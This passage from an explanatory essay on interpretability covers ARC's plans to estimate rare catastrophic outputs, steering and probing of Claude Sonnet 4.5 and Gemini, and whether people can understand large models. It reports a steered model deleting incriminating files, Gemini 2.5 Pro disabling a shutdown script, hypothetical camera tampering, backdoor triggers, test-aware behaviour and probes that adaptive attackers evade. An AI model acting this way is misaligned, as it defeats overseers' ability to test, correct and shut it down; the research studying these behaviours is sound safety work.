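When the loss penalized overestimates and underestimates about equally, the new method beat both search methods and Quadratic Logit Decomposition on the one-layer and four-layer models, and roughly tied with Quadratic Logit Decomposition on the two-layer model. When the loss penalized underestimates heavily, Quadratic Logit Decomposition beat the new method because its estimates tend to be too high. Search is therefore not clearly the best approach even on these small models, and the choice of method depends partly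 on whether an auditor prefers false alarms or missed dangers.

ARC's rule for mechanistic estimates excludes all of these methods, because the extrapolation methods also learn from samples what activations look like and assume that other activations are similar. They use only the last activations before the output and don't explain how the network computed them. A model that waits for 2032 might have ordinary activations on every sampled input. The experiments show that estimating rare outputs of a trained transformer is possible but hard. They don't show whether an explanation would help.

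### One trained layer

ARC has tried to extend its mechanistic methods to trained networks one layer at a time. The simplest case is a network with Gaussian inputs and one very wide hidden layer, where the first layer's weights are random and only the second layer's weights are trained. ARC doesn't expect cumulant propagation to work even here, because that method relies on the high-order cumulants being unimportant.

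For example, suppose X and Y are each independently +1 or −1 at random, and Z is their product. All three have an average of 0 and every pair is uncorrelated, so an estimator that uses only means and covariances would estimate the average of X · Y · Z as 0. The true average is 1, because X · Y · Z equals Z². Trained output weights can pick out a combination like this, which random weights seldom do.

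ARC's alternative starts from the weighted sum that enters the output neuron. This sum is a function f of the inputs, and ARC writes it as a combination of Hermite polynomials, the same kind that cumulant propagation uses for ReLU. The cumulants of f then follow from the coefficients. If there is one input and f(x) = 3x + (x² − 1), for example, the coefficients are 3 and 1, and

- the average is 0
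- the variance is 3² + 2 · 1² = 11
- the third-order cumulant is 6 · 3² · 1 + 8 · 1³ = 62

A real network needs far more coefficients. If the hidden layer is wide enough for the accuracy required, the explanation can list all the ones the estimator needs, and ARC believes that a program could learn them while the network trains. But each cumulant becomes an infinite sum of products of coefficients. When the hidden layer is vastly wider than the input, an estimator has time to approximate this sum by brute force. For less extreme widths, ARC was still looking in 2025 for an efficient way to do the calculation and skip terms too small to matter. A complete solution would still cover only two-layer networks with one trained layer.

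### Trained networks with 10 to 432 weights

The AlgZoo collection contains tiny but fully trained networks. In the family ARC has studied longest, a network reads a sequence of numbers and has to report the position of the second largest. ARC tries to derive each network's accuracy from its weights.

| Weights | Length of sequence | Accuracy | ARC's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 99.99% | Complete |
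| 32 | 3 | 98.5% | More or less complete |
| 432 | 10 | 95.3% | Partial, with no adequate estimate of accuracy |

The network with ten weights of +1 and −1 that finds the smaller of two numbers is a tidied version of the first one here. In the trained version, the difference between the two output scores is

a · x₀ − b · x₁

where a and b are positive and change from one region of possible inputs to another. In two regions that contain pairs of nearly equal numbers, a and b differ by about one part in 2,000. The network therefore makes a mistake only when the numbers are almost the same, and geometry puts the error rate at about one in 13,000. This takes a handful of operations, while sampling would need tens of thousands of runs. In surprise accounting, the explanation costs about 40 bits, of which 22 are for a and b being so nearly equal in those two regions.

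The number of regions grows exponentially with sequence length, so checking every region soon becomes impractical. For the 32-weight network, ARC used approximate symmetries to reduce the number of checks and roughly matched the efficiency of sampling.

For the 432-weight network, ARC looked for features instead. One of the network's 16 neurons holds approximately the largest number seen up to the step before last, and another holds the amount by which the last step raised that maximum. Three more help calculate the maximum with one number left out. This is a sensible way to find the second-largest number. In 3, 9, 5, leaving out the 9 gives a maximum of 5, while leaving out either of the others gives 9. ARC built a network by hand that uses this idea throughout and is right 99 percent of the time, but it needs 22 neurons. In the trained network, most of the other 11 have too many connections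 to explain in the same way. ARC also hasn't dealt with the errors in its approximations.

People outside ARC have since described more of this network's neurons, though partly by watching the network run instead of deriving the neurons' behavior from the weights. ARC would consider matching sampling on this network a major breakthrough. The difficulty comes from the structure that training produces, not from size alone, since cumulant propagation beat sampling on random networks with about 328,000 weights. Large language models can easily do the tasks these tiny networks do.

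### Finding the explanation during training

The matching sampling principle says only that a suitable explanation exists, which is of little use if nobody can find it. ARC has a stronger version, called "train and explain", in which one program trains the network and another produces the explanation. Both receive the same random seed, which fixes the starting weights and the order of the training data, so the explaining program can follow every step of training. It must satisfy

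time to explain ≤ constant × time to train

and, with its help, the estimator must be at least as accurate as sampling on average over random seeds. If explaining takes as long as training, developers pay twice as much for the model. ARC calls this a small price for avoiding a catastrophe. Wu and colleagues make a similar conjecture, that a mechanistic method can match any other estimation method if it has a record of how training chose the weights.

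Such a record can contain information that is hard to recover from the finished network. Suppose someone generates a million random networks and keeps the one with the highest average output. That average might be nearly five standard deviations above the estimator's prediction, only because of the selection. A program with access to the selection process can supply a higher expected value, which the estimator has to use without being able to verify it. ARC accepts this because the explaining program must be accurate on average over many training runs.

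ARC doesn't yet know what form these explanations should take, but its best guess is that they are a kind of compression. AlphaZero, for instance, learned to play board games entirely from games against itself. A short program containing the rules, the learning algorithm and a random seed would reproduce all its weights, but would take as long to run as the original training. An explanation might consist of this program together with a series of longer programs that reach the same result faster. ARC calls these ideas half-baked and fully understands only trivial examples. It says continued failure to find good examples would be a bad sign.

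### The no-coincidence principle

All this rests on what ARC calls the no-coincidence principle, the belief that if something happens that a simple estimate makes extremely unlikely, there is a structural reason for it. For example, a reversible circuit never gives the same output for two different inputs, so it only rearranges the possible strings of bits. With three bits there are eight strings and 40,320 ways to arrange them, so a random arrangement has a 1 in 40,320 chance of leaving every string in place. With a hundred bits the chance is negligible. If a large circuit still leaves every string unchanged, there must be a reason, perhaps that its second half undoes the first.

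ARC has also stated a formal version, which concerns reversible circuits with 3n bits. The coincidence in question is that no input ending in n zeros gives an output ending in n zeros. If n is 10, about a million inputs end in ten zeros, and a random arrangement would send about a thousand of them to outputs that also do, so having none at all would be astonishing. ARC conjectures that there is a single checking program with two properties:

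- For every circuit with this coincidence, some explanation makes the program accept.
- For 99 percent of random circuits, no explanation makes the program accept.

Neither the program's running time nor the length of the explanations may grow faster than some fixed power of the circuit's size. The program may accept a few circuits that lack the property, so an accepted explanation doesn't have to be a proof.

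David Matolcsi, who worked at ARC from 2023 to January 2025 and left because he doubted its plans, finds the general principle plausible but dubious. One possible counterexample is the Hadamard conjecture. This is the conjecture that for every multiple of four there is a square table with that many rows, filled with +1s and −1s, in which any two rows agree in exactly half of their positions. Mathematicians overwhelmingly expected it to be true, but Matolcsi and others at ARC could find no simple argument for it. ARC is more or less committed to the view that the conjecture either is false or has a simple explanation they missed.

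### Christiano's two bets

Paul Christiano, who returned to ARC as executive director in 2026, describes its plan as two bets. One is that every computational phenomenon has a good explanation. For example, simulated billiard balls may unexpectedly gather on one side of the table, or a search algorithm expected to succeed 1 percent of the time may succeed 99 percent of the time. Christiano argues that in essentially every such case, people have eventually understood the result well enough to predict it. On this view, neural networks differ from other computations only in being more complex. Christiano thinks this is very likely true.

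ARC's other bet is that finding an explanation isn't much harder than finding the phenomenon. Mathematicians have found, and usually explained, thousands of patterns by hand. Gradient descent, the standard method for training networks, now finds far more complicated behavior, and ARC hopes gradient descent can find the explanations too. Christiano puts the chance of this below 50%.

AlgZoo is some evidence against this second bet, because one of its networks, with only 432 weights, is easy to train, but people have tried hard to explain it without success. However, they worked mostly by hand, and the bet is about an automated search that no one has designed yet.

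Christiano gives ARC about a 10 percent chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI systems make its researchers' work obsolete. Those goals include explaining models trained on real-world data and answering questions about them that can't be answered by sampling. Christiano considers the attempt worthwhile because of a 20 to 30 percent chance that existing methods of aligning and controlling AI stop working before AI becomes broadly superhuman. If ARC's bets are wrong, it has a good chance of finding out within 6 to 12 months. Matolcsi put the chance that the ambitious plan works at about zero, mainly because ARC had so little of what it would need.

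### Programs that hide their structure

Cryptography gives a reason to doubt that an explanation can always be found from the finished network. Most cryptographers believe that a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that no efficient algorithm can tell which of several equivalent programs it came from (indistinguishability obfuscation). ARC accepts that if someone scrambled a network's weights this way, analyzing them would be hopeless in the worst case. The network could contain a trigger for harmful behavior that neither its weights nor any practical number of test runs would reveal.

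This is one reason ARC wants to watch training. A program that records each structure as training adds it to the weights doesn't have to unscramble the finished network. None of this is evidence that ordinary training obfuscates networks, but ARC wants a method that would work even if it did.

The explaining program has to start watching early in training, however. A company might further train a model it first trained years ago, to use it for a new purpose. If nobody recorded the original training, the program would have missed most of the model's structure. Matolcsi thought this could be fatal to ARC's plans unless the company agreed to train a new model from scratch.

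Some triggers would also be absent from training. ARC imagines a model that acts catastrophically when it sees the prime factors of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number published as a challenge to codebreakers. Developers can't factor the number, so they can't produce the dangerous input or train on it. ARC wants to remove the behavior anyway, by estimating what the model does over a distribution that includes inputs nobody can generate.

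### Room for rare scheming

Matolcsi's main objection is that an explanation could leave out something important. In the plan as he knew it, an automated search with a limited budget would build the explanation piece by piece, starting with whatever was most important and easiest to explain. Some things have no explanation inside the network. GPT-2 follows "Barack" with "Obama" because of events in the world, so the explanation has to include this as an unexplained fact. But it might then also include, as another unexplained fact, that the model behaves well whenever someone asks it to, which would defeat the purpose.

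Requiring the search to explain more creates the opposite problem. A model might represent that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth without representing that gravity causes both. A search rewarded for deeper explanations could use its compute to rediscover Newton's theory, which the model doesn't use.

The search for explanations might miss scheming entirely. When a network learns a useful fact, its predictions improve, and training rewards this. But a plan to misbehave in rare circumstances doesn't affect performance during training, so nothing obviously leads the search to explain it. Matolcsi saw no way to design a search that reliably covers scheming without also covering countless other things that don't affect performance.

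Christiano replied in 2026 that ARC no longer needs to divide up a budget in this way. For a system that only computes, the explanation must now cover everything, with no facts accepted as given. For instance, it should be possible to derive how much losing the queen lowers a chess program's chance of winning, more accurately than by playing a set of games. The explanation would describe all the structure that training put into the system. The estimator's own calculations would handle details with no structure, such as the exact answers of a part that behaves randomly.

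This answers the objection by making the task more ambitious. An explanation of all the structure in a network would include any structure that produces scheming, but ARC can't yet give one for a network with 432 weights. Christiano expects such an explanation to work for typical questions about the network, but says a very specific question may need extra information. A question about one particular kind of catastrophe could be that specific.

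### Inputs from the real world

When no known formula describes the inputs, as with questions to a chatbot, one solution is to train a generator, a second network that turns random numbers into realistic inputs. In ARC's example, a generator produces pictures of animals and a classifier labels them. Together they form one larger computation whose inputs are random numbers, so the matching sampling principle applies.

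But the generator learned from real pictures, so its weights contain facts about the world that no calculation can derive. The problem has moved from the classifier to the generator. An AI agent depends on even more of the outside world. To explain why it does well on a set of tasks, we need to know that its calculator gives correct answers, what is on the websites it reads, and how the people it talks to behave.

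ARC now plans to learn such facts from data, as language models do, and take them as given when it explains the network's behavior. Christiano argues that a preference for simple facts would keep these assumptions from hiding anything dangerous. The fact that "Obama" follows "Barack" is simple and takes up a tiny part of a model. The claim that a particular model always behaves well is about as complicated as the model itself, so a system that prefers simple facts would not take it as given. The argument is reasonable, but ARC has not tested it. Christiano wants to explain networks in closed settings first, such as a Python interpreter, and expects that if ARC fails, it will probably fail there too.

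### Good results for unusual reasons

Better estimates don't help if the model can fool the catastrophe detector. ARC illustrates this with an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. The system's developers train it to keep the diamond visible on the cameras. It can do this by stopping thieves or by letting a thief take the diamond and feeding the cameras a picture of it, and the cameras show the same thing in both cases.

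Mechanistic anomaly detection is a proposal for telling the cases apart. During training, the cameras normally show a diamond because there is a diamond in the vault. If a program had an explanation of this, it could flag any later case in which the cameras show a diamond for a different reason. Let C be 1 when the detector reports a catastrophe, and let A be 1 when the detector reports that all is well but for an unusual reason. ARC would then train the model to minimize the average of

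max(C, A)

so that tampering with the cameras counts as much as losing the diamond. The scheme requires a detector good enough that the model can fool it only on purpose, since an accidental error that also occurred in training would be part of the normal explanation.

One difficulty is that new reasons can be harmless. If someone replaces a camera, the picture of the diamond reaches the screen in a new way, and the program should not raise an alarm. Matolcsi describes another difficulty, which is that people often explain events by goals. For example, they expect food in a shop because the staff are competent and it is their job to stock the shelves. An explanation of the vault might be that a capable system is trying to make the cameras show a diamond. This fits both honest protection and tampering, so the program would not flag either one. But explanations that never mention goals would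 become enormous in a world full of people and AI systems, and Matolcsi knew of no principle for deciding how many goals to allow.

ARC believes that mechanistic anomaly detection, if it worked, would solve both deceptive alignment and reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score without doing what its developers wanted. But ARC says nobody has turned the idea into a precise mathematical conjecture or found serious evidence for it. ARC has mostly set the idea aside while it tries to explain why models perform well.

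## Steering and probing a model without explaining it

Developers already change the behavior of commercial models with steering vectors and monitor them with probes, without the kind of explanation ARC is looking for. In 2025, Anthropic used steering to find out whether a new model behaved well only because it recognized its safety tests. Google uses probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks.

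### A model that recognized its tests

Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic tested it on 100 invented scenarios designed to elicit misbehavior, such as a model deleting evidence against itself. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) reports that Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved in none of them, while its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 4, misbehaved in about 11 percent. But more than 80 percent of Sonnet 4.5's responses also included a remark that the scenario looked like a test.

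The auditors couldn't discard those responses and count the rest, because the model might recognize a test without mentioning it. They used a sparse autoencoder to compare the final model with a version from earlier in training. Features for fake, fictional and machine-generated text had become more active on tests of misbehavior, which suggested that such unspoken recognition was possible. Other models also seem to represent the difference between tests and ordinary use. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* found that simple probes on Llama-3.3-70B could tell the two apart and correctly classified existing safety tests as tests.

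### Computing a steering vector

To weaken this recognition, the auditors needed a direction in the activations that represented it. They got one by running the model on "The following is a fictional scenario." and "The following is a real scenario." and recording the activations at the last token of each. If h₊ and h₋ are the two lists of activations, the steering vector is

v = h₊ − h₋

Much of what the two prompts have in common cancels out, so v should mainly represent the difference between fictional and real. The auditors then ran the model on the test scenarios and replaced its activations h at every token with

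h′ = h − α · v

where α sets the strength. Suppose the activations are (2, 1, 5) for the fictional prompt and (0, 1, 4) for the real one, so that v is (2, 0, 1). With α at 0.5, activations of (3, 2, 2) in a test scenario become (2, 2, 1.5). If α is too small, nothing changes, and if it is too large, the model writes nonsense. The auditors set the strength by trial and error and used a classifier to exclude garbled responses.

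They made four vectors from pairs of prompts and took another ten from the sparse autoencoder's features. Subtracting any of the 14 made the model mention tests less often. Subtracting some of them also made it misbehave. The rate of misbehavior was 8 to 9 percent for the most effective vectors and 0 to 5 percent for most of the others.

In one scenario, the model learns that it has been leaking company techniques to students and that a compliance scan will soon find this. It has a chance to delete the files without leaving a record. Sonnet 4.5 normally refused to delete them and didn't mention a test. When the auditors subtracted a vector representing the idea of being tested, it did its routine work and then deleted the files. This suggests that unspoken recognition of the test had contributed to the refusal. But the steered model also didn't reason about the deletion, which is unusual,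 so steering may have made it reason less well.

### Checking for side effects

To test whether any disturbance of this size would cause misbehavior, the auditors subtracted ten randomly chosen features, scaled to the same length as the features they had selected. The model mentioned tests somewhat less often but never misbehaved. This is a weaker control for the vectors made from pairs of prompts, because the auditors hadn't scaled those to a standard length.

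Anthropic also tested steering in 50 scenarios about sabotaging research, where it raised misbehavior from zero to a few percent, compared with over 40 percent for Sonnet 4. In scenarios about financial crime, misbehavior stayed at zero. Recognizing tests therefore seems to explain only part of the improvement over Sonnet 4. Anthropic found no sign that the model was trying to fool its testers. Recognizing a test may just make the model's ethical principles more prominent.

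A vector might also combine recognizing tests with behaving ethically. Subtracting it could then make a model misbehave even if the model would behave well outside the lab. Anthropic considers this unlikely because neither the prompts nor the selected features refer to good or bad behavior, but could not rule it out.

A replication makes this possibility harder to dismiss. Smith's *UK AISI Team Finds Control Steering Vectors Skew GLM-5 Alignment Tests* reports that researchers at the UK AI Security Institute tried the method on the open model GLM-5, using a test that tempts models to commit blackmail. A control vector made from two sentences about placing a book on the top or bottom shelf reportedly changed the blackmail rate about as much as a vector meant to suppress recognition of tests. Steering toward the bottom shelf usually led to blackmail, while steering toward the top shelf often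 led GLM-5 to say it was being tested. The researchers still think Anthropic probably detected a real effect, but unrelated vectors aren't always neutral controls.

Researchers can avoid some of this uncertainty by studying a model whose behavior outside tests they already know. *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models To Act Like They Are Deployed* uses a model trained to write a certain kind of annotation in its Python code during tests but not in ordinary use. Steering made the model act during tests as it would in ordinary use. Researchers have no known behavior like this to check the Sonnet 4.5 results against. The 8 percent figure is the largest effect among 14 vectors, measured on scenarios very similar to some Anthropic had used in training. It is good evidence that the score of zero was too favorable, but it isn't an estimate of how often the model misbehaves in real use.

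Steering can also change behaviors that nobody meant to change. In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) measured how steering affected 67 behaviors in three open models. Side effects were common and often asymmetric, meaning that steering one behavior could affect a second more than steering the second affected the first. The researchers could largely predict these effects from the model's activations before steering it, which would let auditors reject some steering vectors before using them.

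A more capable model might notice that it is being steered. *Steering Awareness* (2025) reports that models trained to detect steering did so up to 95.5 percent of the time, even for concepts not in their training. Detecting the steering didn't help them resist it, and on one test of factual questions they were easier to steer than before the training. But a model that detects steering has a new reason to conclude that someone is testing it.

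### Training a linear probe

A probe reads activations without changing them. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks in prompts to Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. Each training prompt had a label of 1 for an attack or 0 for a harmless request. Cybersecurity experts chose and labeled many of the prompts, including harmless ones that are hard to classify, such as a request to explain how hackers broke into the credit bureau Equifax in 2017.

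The researchers ran Gemini on each prompt and recorded its activations at one middle layer, giving one list, x, for each token. A linear probe consists of a list of weights, w, and one extra number, b. It calculates

s = (average of w · x over all tokens) + b

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−s))

where w · x means multiplying each activation by its weight and adding up the results, and p is the estimated probability of an attack. Training adjusts w and b to reduce the average loss, which is −ln(p) for an attack and −ln(1 − p) for a harmless prompt. If the probe gives an attack a probability of 0.9, the loss is 0.11. If it gives 0.1, the loss is 2.30.

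The probe doesn't change Gemini's weights and is tiny compared with the model. *Beyond Linear Probes* (2025) lists a linear probe with 5,377 parameters for Google's open model Gemma 3 27B. In the paper's preliminary experiments, probes recognized harmful prompts better than several far larger language models did.

The probe flags a prompt when p is above a threshold. A lower threshold catches more attacks but also flags more harmless prompts. Kramár and colleagues chose the threshold on separate data, counting an error on an ordinary prompt ten times as heavily as a missed attack, because real attacks are rare. If one prompt in 10,000 is an attack, a probe that flags 1 percent of harmless prompts raises about 100 false alarms for every attack.

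### Cheap detection and its failures

The table compares the linear probe with the probe that Kramár and colleagues selected for further work and with Gemini 2.5 Flash, which they prompted to classify the same requests.

| Error | Linear probe | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flags ordinary short prompts | 1.1% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Flags harmless security questions | 11.4% | 6.7% | 14.1% |
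| Misses short attacks | 13.7% | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Misses attacks inside very long prompts | 99.1% | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Misses attacks that build up over a conversation | 63.3% | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Misses attacks rewritten as part of a story | 47.6% | 42.5% | 20.7% |

The linear probe fails on long prompts because it averages over every token. Suppose 50 tokens of an attack contribute 4 each, all other tokens contribute −1, and b is zero. In a prompt of 100 tokens, the average is 1.5 and p is 0.82. In a prompt of 100,000 tokens, the average is almost −1 and p falls to 0.27, although the attack is the same.

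The selected probe is no longer linear. It calculates weighted averages over windows of ten tokens and keeps the highest, so harmless text elsewhere can't hide an attack. But a long prompt also gives a probe more chances to make a mistake. An earlier method that takes the highest running average of a linear probe's scores missed only 1.7 percent of attacks in long prompts, but it flagged 75 percent of harmless conversations about security.

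Running the selected probe costs less than a ten-thousandth as much as running a language model as a classifier, because Gemini has already computed the activations. Kramár and colleagues also combined the two, using the probe for clear cases and Gemini 2.5 Flash for the uncertain 8 percent. The combination had a lower error than either one alone, though the margins of uncertainty were wide. Google has since put probes informed by this work into user-facing Gemini products. The probes are useful filters, but they did not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt their prompts to get past them.

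### Probes for deception

An expert can usually tell whether a prompt asks for a cyberattack by reading it. Examples of deception are harder to label, because whether a model is being deceptive depends partly on what it represents as true. Researchers often create these examples by instructing a model to lie.

*Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) trained probes on pairs of identical answers, where only the preceding instructions made one honest and the other deceptive. It measured the chance that a probe gives a deceptive example a higher score than an honest one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Three of the five probes scored 1.0 on familiar data, but none scored above 0.72 on two unfamiliar sets combined. Most did well on the unfamiliar set where deception again depended on the instructions, but none scored above 0.71 on the other, where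 the answers themselves differed.

A probe from earlier research scored 0.96 on that harder set using the larger Llama-3.3-70B, so bigger models may make deception easier to detect. But *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) found that probes on the same Llama model can fail badly. Its probes scored above 0.95 on the kind of data they had trained on, but a probe trained on one unusual kind of lying scored about 0.28 on more ordinary kinds of true and false statements. This is worse than guessing, because the probe tended to rank the true statements as the lies.

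### DeepMind's pragmatic approach

*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* explains why Google DeepMind's interpretability team stopped trying to reverse-engineer whole networks, and uses the Sonnet 4.5 audit as its main example. It recommends that researchers pick a long-term goal, then a proxy task that measures progress toward that goal on a current model. For example, the goal could be to stop future models from acting differently when tested, and the proxy task could be to suppress Sonnet 4.5's recognition of tests.

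The team also recommends trying the simplest methods first, including prompting, reading a model's written reasoning, steering and probing. In one of its own projects, Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished a set of math problems. The researchers read its reasoning and found that instructions to both finish the problems and allow the shutdown had confused it. When they told the model that shutdown took priority, it always complied, so they didn't need to examine its activations.

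DeepMind's reasons are partly practical. Current models now show behavior that researchers could once only speculate about, such as recognizing when they are being tested. The team wants its work to be useful within about ten years, and especially within two to five in case powerful AI arrives soon. It believes complete reverse-engineering is still far from achievable, because dictionaries leave large errors and self-repair confuses experiments. It expects networks to contain some clear structure that drives their main behavior and many messy rules of thumb. Researchers can often use the clear part without understanding the rest.

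The team's experience with sparse autoencoders also influenced this view. The team spent much of 2024 improving the autoencoders' reconstruction scores but learned little from this about whether they were useful. It learned more from practical tests, such as the one on detecting harmful prompts. According to the team, the best vector in the Sonnet 4.5 audit came from a single pair of prompts, not from an autoencoder. Autoencoder features still had some use in longer automated audits of Sonnet 4.5, where the feature for fake or suspicious content was one of the two vectors that increased several kinds of bad behavior.

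DeepMind warns that researchers can overfit to a proxy. A lie detector that recognizes only explicit admissions, such as "I should lie now", could get a perfect score on a benchmark but miss real strategic deception. The team advises researchers to keep looking for ways the proxy could diverge from the goal, to test on different kinds of data and to replace a proxy that stops tracking the goal. In the Sonnet 4.5 audit, for example, it would have been a mistake to search for the vector that caused the most misbehavior, because for any model, enough searching would probably find a vector that makes it misbehave, whether or not it recognizes tests.

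### Properties that nobody can name or label

Someone who makes a steering vector or a probe has to name a property and supply examples with and without it. They also have to assume that the model represents the property the same way in new situations.

Naming the property could become difficult if models develop concepts that people lack. A future model might distinguish tests from real use by a combination of cues that no human has noticed. A vector built from prompts about "fictional" and "real" scenarios would then capture only part of what the model uses, and subtracting it might stop the model from talking about tests without changing how it behaves in them. Something similar may already happen in Sonnet 4.5, where several vectors made the model mention tests less but caused no misbehavior. The model might also have behaved well even if it hadn't recognized the tests, and the experiment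 doesn't show which explanation is right.

Even a property with a familiar name, such as deception, can be impossible to label. To collect examples of a model deceiving people on its own initiative, researchers need to know what the model represents as true and why it answered as it did. In the shutdown experiment, someone who saw only Gemini's actions might have labeled them as resistance to shutdown, and a probe trained on those labels might have learned to detect confusion instead. A probe trained only on lies that researchers caught may likewise learn to recognize lies that are easy to catch.

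Instructing a model to lie gives clear labels, but a probe trained on them may detect the instruction instead of the lie. *Rift* (2026) describes a probe on a small Qwen model. The probe was trained on lies about geography and perfectly detected lies about science and history. But all the lies followed the same template, so the probe may have learned the template instead of anything about deception.

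Further training can also change how a model represents a property. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* compared models before and after the training that turns them into chatbots. Afterward, the direction for sycophantic lies, which tell users what they want to hear, was less similar to the directions for other falsehoods, and probes transferred less well between them. A probe that works on one version of a model may therefore fail on the next, and developers need new labeled examples to find out.

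### Feedback from real models

DeepMind would reply that untested theories about future models are even less reliable. It can't study those models yet, and it considers Sonnet 4.5 one of the best available substitutes for learning which methods suppress a model's recognition that it is being tested. Where current models are too poor a substitute, it would usually rather wait than build a method without feedback. It still considers full reverse-engineering a reasonable bet for some researchers, but wants them to show that it helps with real tasks.

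The AI researcher Richard Ngo objects in a comment on the essay that important discoveries usually come from open-ended curiosity, and that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how their theories would be used. DeepMind's main example partly supports him. According to the essay, the steering experiment began when Lindsey's team at Anthropic wondered what would happen if the model thought it was in real use, and no proxy task had led them to that question. But they could answer it only by experimenting on a real model.

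The work on Gemini's probes supports DeepMind's approach, because tests on long prompts exposed a failure that tests on short prompts had missed, and the researchers then designed a better probe. This worked because the researchers had inserted the attacks and could count the ones the probe missed. For deception, the team accepts that it may be reasonable to postpone work on lie detectors until researchers have better natural examples. Until then, researchers can train models to keep secrets or pursue hidden goals, which provides correct labels, but a detector that works on those models may fail on a model that learned to deceive by itself.

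## Whether people can and must understand the explanation

DeepMind's team stopped trying to reverse-engineer whole networks because that goal seemed too distant. Some critics go further and argue that no person could fully understand a large model, however long the research took. ARC's plan depends on a different claim, that nobody needs to understand the model because a program can use the explanation. Someone could accept either claim without the other.

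### The argument that people cannot

The critics' argument has four steps.

1. A large model's behavior depends on more detail than anyone can hold in mind.
2. Any account that a person can hold in mind therefore leaves some of the detail out.
3. An account that leaves detail out cannot rule out hidden structure in the part it omits.
4. A person therefore cannot be sure, from such an account, that the model will never do something dangerous.

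In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott argue for the first two steps. An advanced model's weights take up terabytes. An explanation that fits in a person's short-term memory is about a paragraph long, or less than a kilobyte, at least a billion times smaller. If a paragraph could capture what the model does, they argue, the model could probably be far smaller. They also quote the neural network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, who said in a 2018 interview that if simple rules were enough to recognize pedestrians in images, people would have solved the problem long ago.

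File size is only a rough guide, though. A short program and a random seed determine AlphaZero's weights, so a large file can have a short description, even if that description doesn't help anyone understand how the network chooses its moves. ARC's network for finding the second-largest number has 432 weights, which would fit on a page, but nobody has fully explained them. The number of parts a model uses at once is better evidence for the first step. By inneratom-ai's count, the largest Gemma 3 model needs about 286,000 neurons for a single token.

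Hendrycks and Hiscott worry most about edge cases. A summary keeps the general pattern and drops the exceptions, but much of a model's complexity may exist to handle exceptions, and the risks often lie there. They describe two explanations that held up poorly outside the data they were based on. In a 2021 study, researchers found a clear pattern in the sentences that most strongly activated one neuron in the language model BERT, but the neuron responded to different kinds of sentences in another dataset. In 2023, DeepMind researchers spent months identifying parts of Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, that seemed to handle a particular task. Those parts did worse when the task's format changed slightly.

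Hendrycks and Hiscott conclude that researchers should study models the way meteorologists study the weather, through large-scale patterns instead of single molecules. They recommend looking at activity across many neurons and changing it directly, as steering does. The comparison works less well for rare dangers, because the effects of individual molecules mostly average out, whereas a backdoor is a small mechanism that has a large effect when triggered.

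Christopher Potts (2025) is more hopeful. In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, he replies that neural networks should be easier to understand than living things because they are closed, deterministic systems that people built, and that biologists don't seem discouraged. But Ayonrinde and Jaburi describe networks as grown rather than built, and researchers don't yet understand whole networks even though they have exact access to every part. Safety may also require showing that a network contains nothing unexpected, which biologists rarely have to show about an organism.

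The third step comes from a comment on Gao's essay *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, which defends full understanding as a goal. The commenter argues that reality is very detailed and that AI systems inherit much of this detail, so no person can keep all of it in mind. To be certain of an answer about a model, a person would have to show that no structure in the model invalidates it.

This is too strong as a general rule. Gross and colleagues' shorter proofs don't explain every detail of their small transformer, but they still guarantee a certain accuracy, because a program calculates how much the unexplained parts could lower it. A person can follow the mechanism and leave the rest to the program. But the guarantees got weaker as the proofs got shorter, and a related method gave no useful guarantee for a whole language model. So for large models, the third step describes the limits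 of current methods, but it isn't logically necessary.

### One question at a time

A person might study only the parts of a model that bear on a particular question, just as people can look up a Wikipedia article without memorizing the whole site. Gao's critic thinks this reply fails too, because the answer to a single question can still depend on a part that nobody thought to examine.

Understanding on demand is much better suited to investigating known behavior than to guaranteeing that something will never happen. To answer "Why did the model end this line with 'rabbit'?", researchers only need to explain a single run. They can record every activation in that run, change the suspected cause and see whether the word changes. They can ignore a backdoor whose trigger wasn't in the prompt, because it doesn't affect the answer. But "Will the model ever help someone build a weapon?" is a question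 about every possible input. Explaining a thousand refusals wouldn't settle it, since an unusual input might activate parts of the model that played no role in any of them.

A mathematician who commented on Gao's essay suggests that every small region of inputs might have its own explanation, with no single explanation covering them all. A guarantee would then require a huge number of explanations and an argument that together they cover every relevant input. ARC found a version of this problem in its tiny networks, where the number of regions with their own formula grows exponentially with the length of the input sequence.

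A more modest goal is an answer that is more reliable than anything from probes or behavioral tests, even if it isn't certain. The critic is less optimistic about this than before. Two practical obstacles are self-repair and "negative heads", attention heads that make the right answer less likely, like the two that Wang and colleagues couldn't explain in GPT-2 small. The critic also doubts that this goal differs much from the pragmatic approach, but still wants ambitious projects to continue, partly because their results are more likely to apply to very different AI systems. Gao concedes that full understanding may be impossible but thinks it is worth attempting because the payoff would be so large.

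How much detail an explanation needs also depends on its purpose. Ayonrinde and Jaburi quote the researcher Dmitry Vaintrob as saying that people can only interpret a network "at a given scale of precision". A rough explanation may be enough to steer a model, but certifying it requires a much more precise one. At the highest precision, the explanation would include a lot of noise along with the structure.

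### Concepts that people lack

Extra time won't help if some of a model's concepts are beyond people altogether. A model may use concepts that people don't yet understand, and people may be able to learn some of these with effort or a good explanation. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call the rest "alien concepts", which affect the model's behavior but which nobody can translate into human terms.

They conjecture that few or no alien concepts are vital to a model's behavior, and call this the Principle of Explanatory Optimism. It applies to systems that contain explanatory knowledge, such as networks that have learned general methods instead of memorizing answers. In its strong form, people can understand everything important to such a system's behavior, as long as the system falls within some class of complexity. In its weak form, they can understand most of it. Both forms assume that people can take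 as much time as they need and use notes, software and well-designed explanations.

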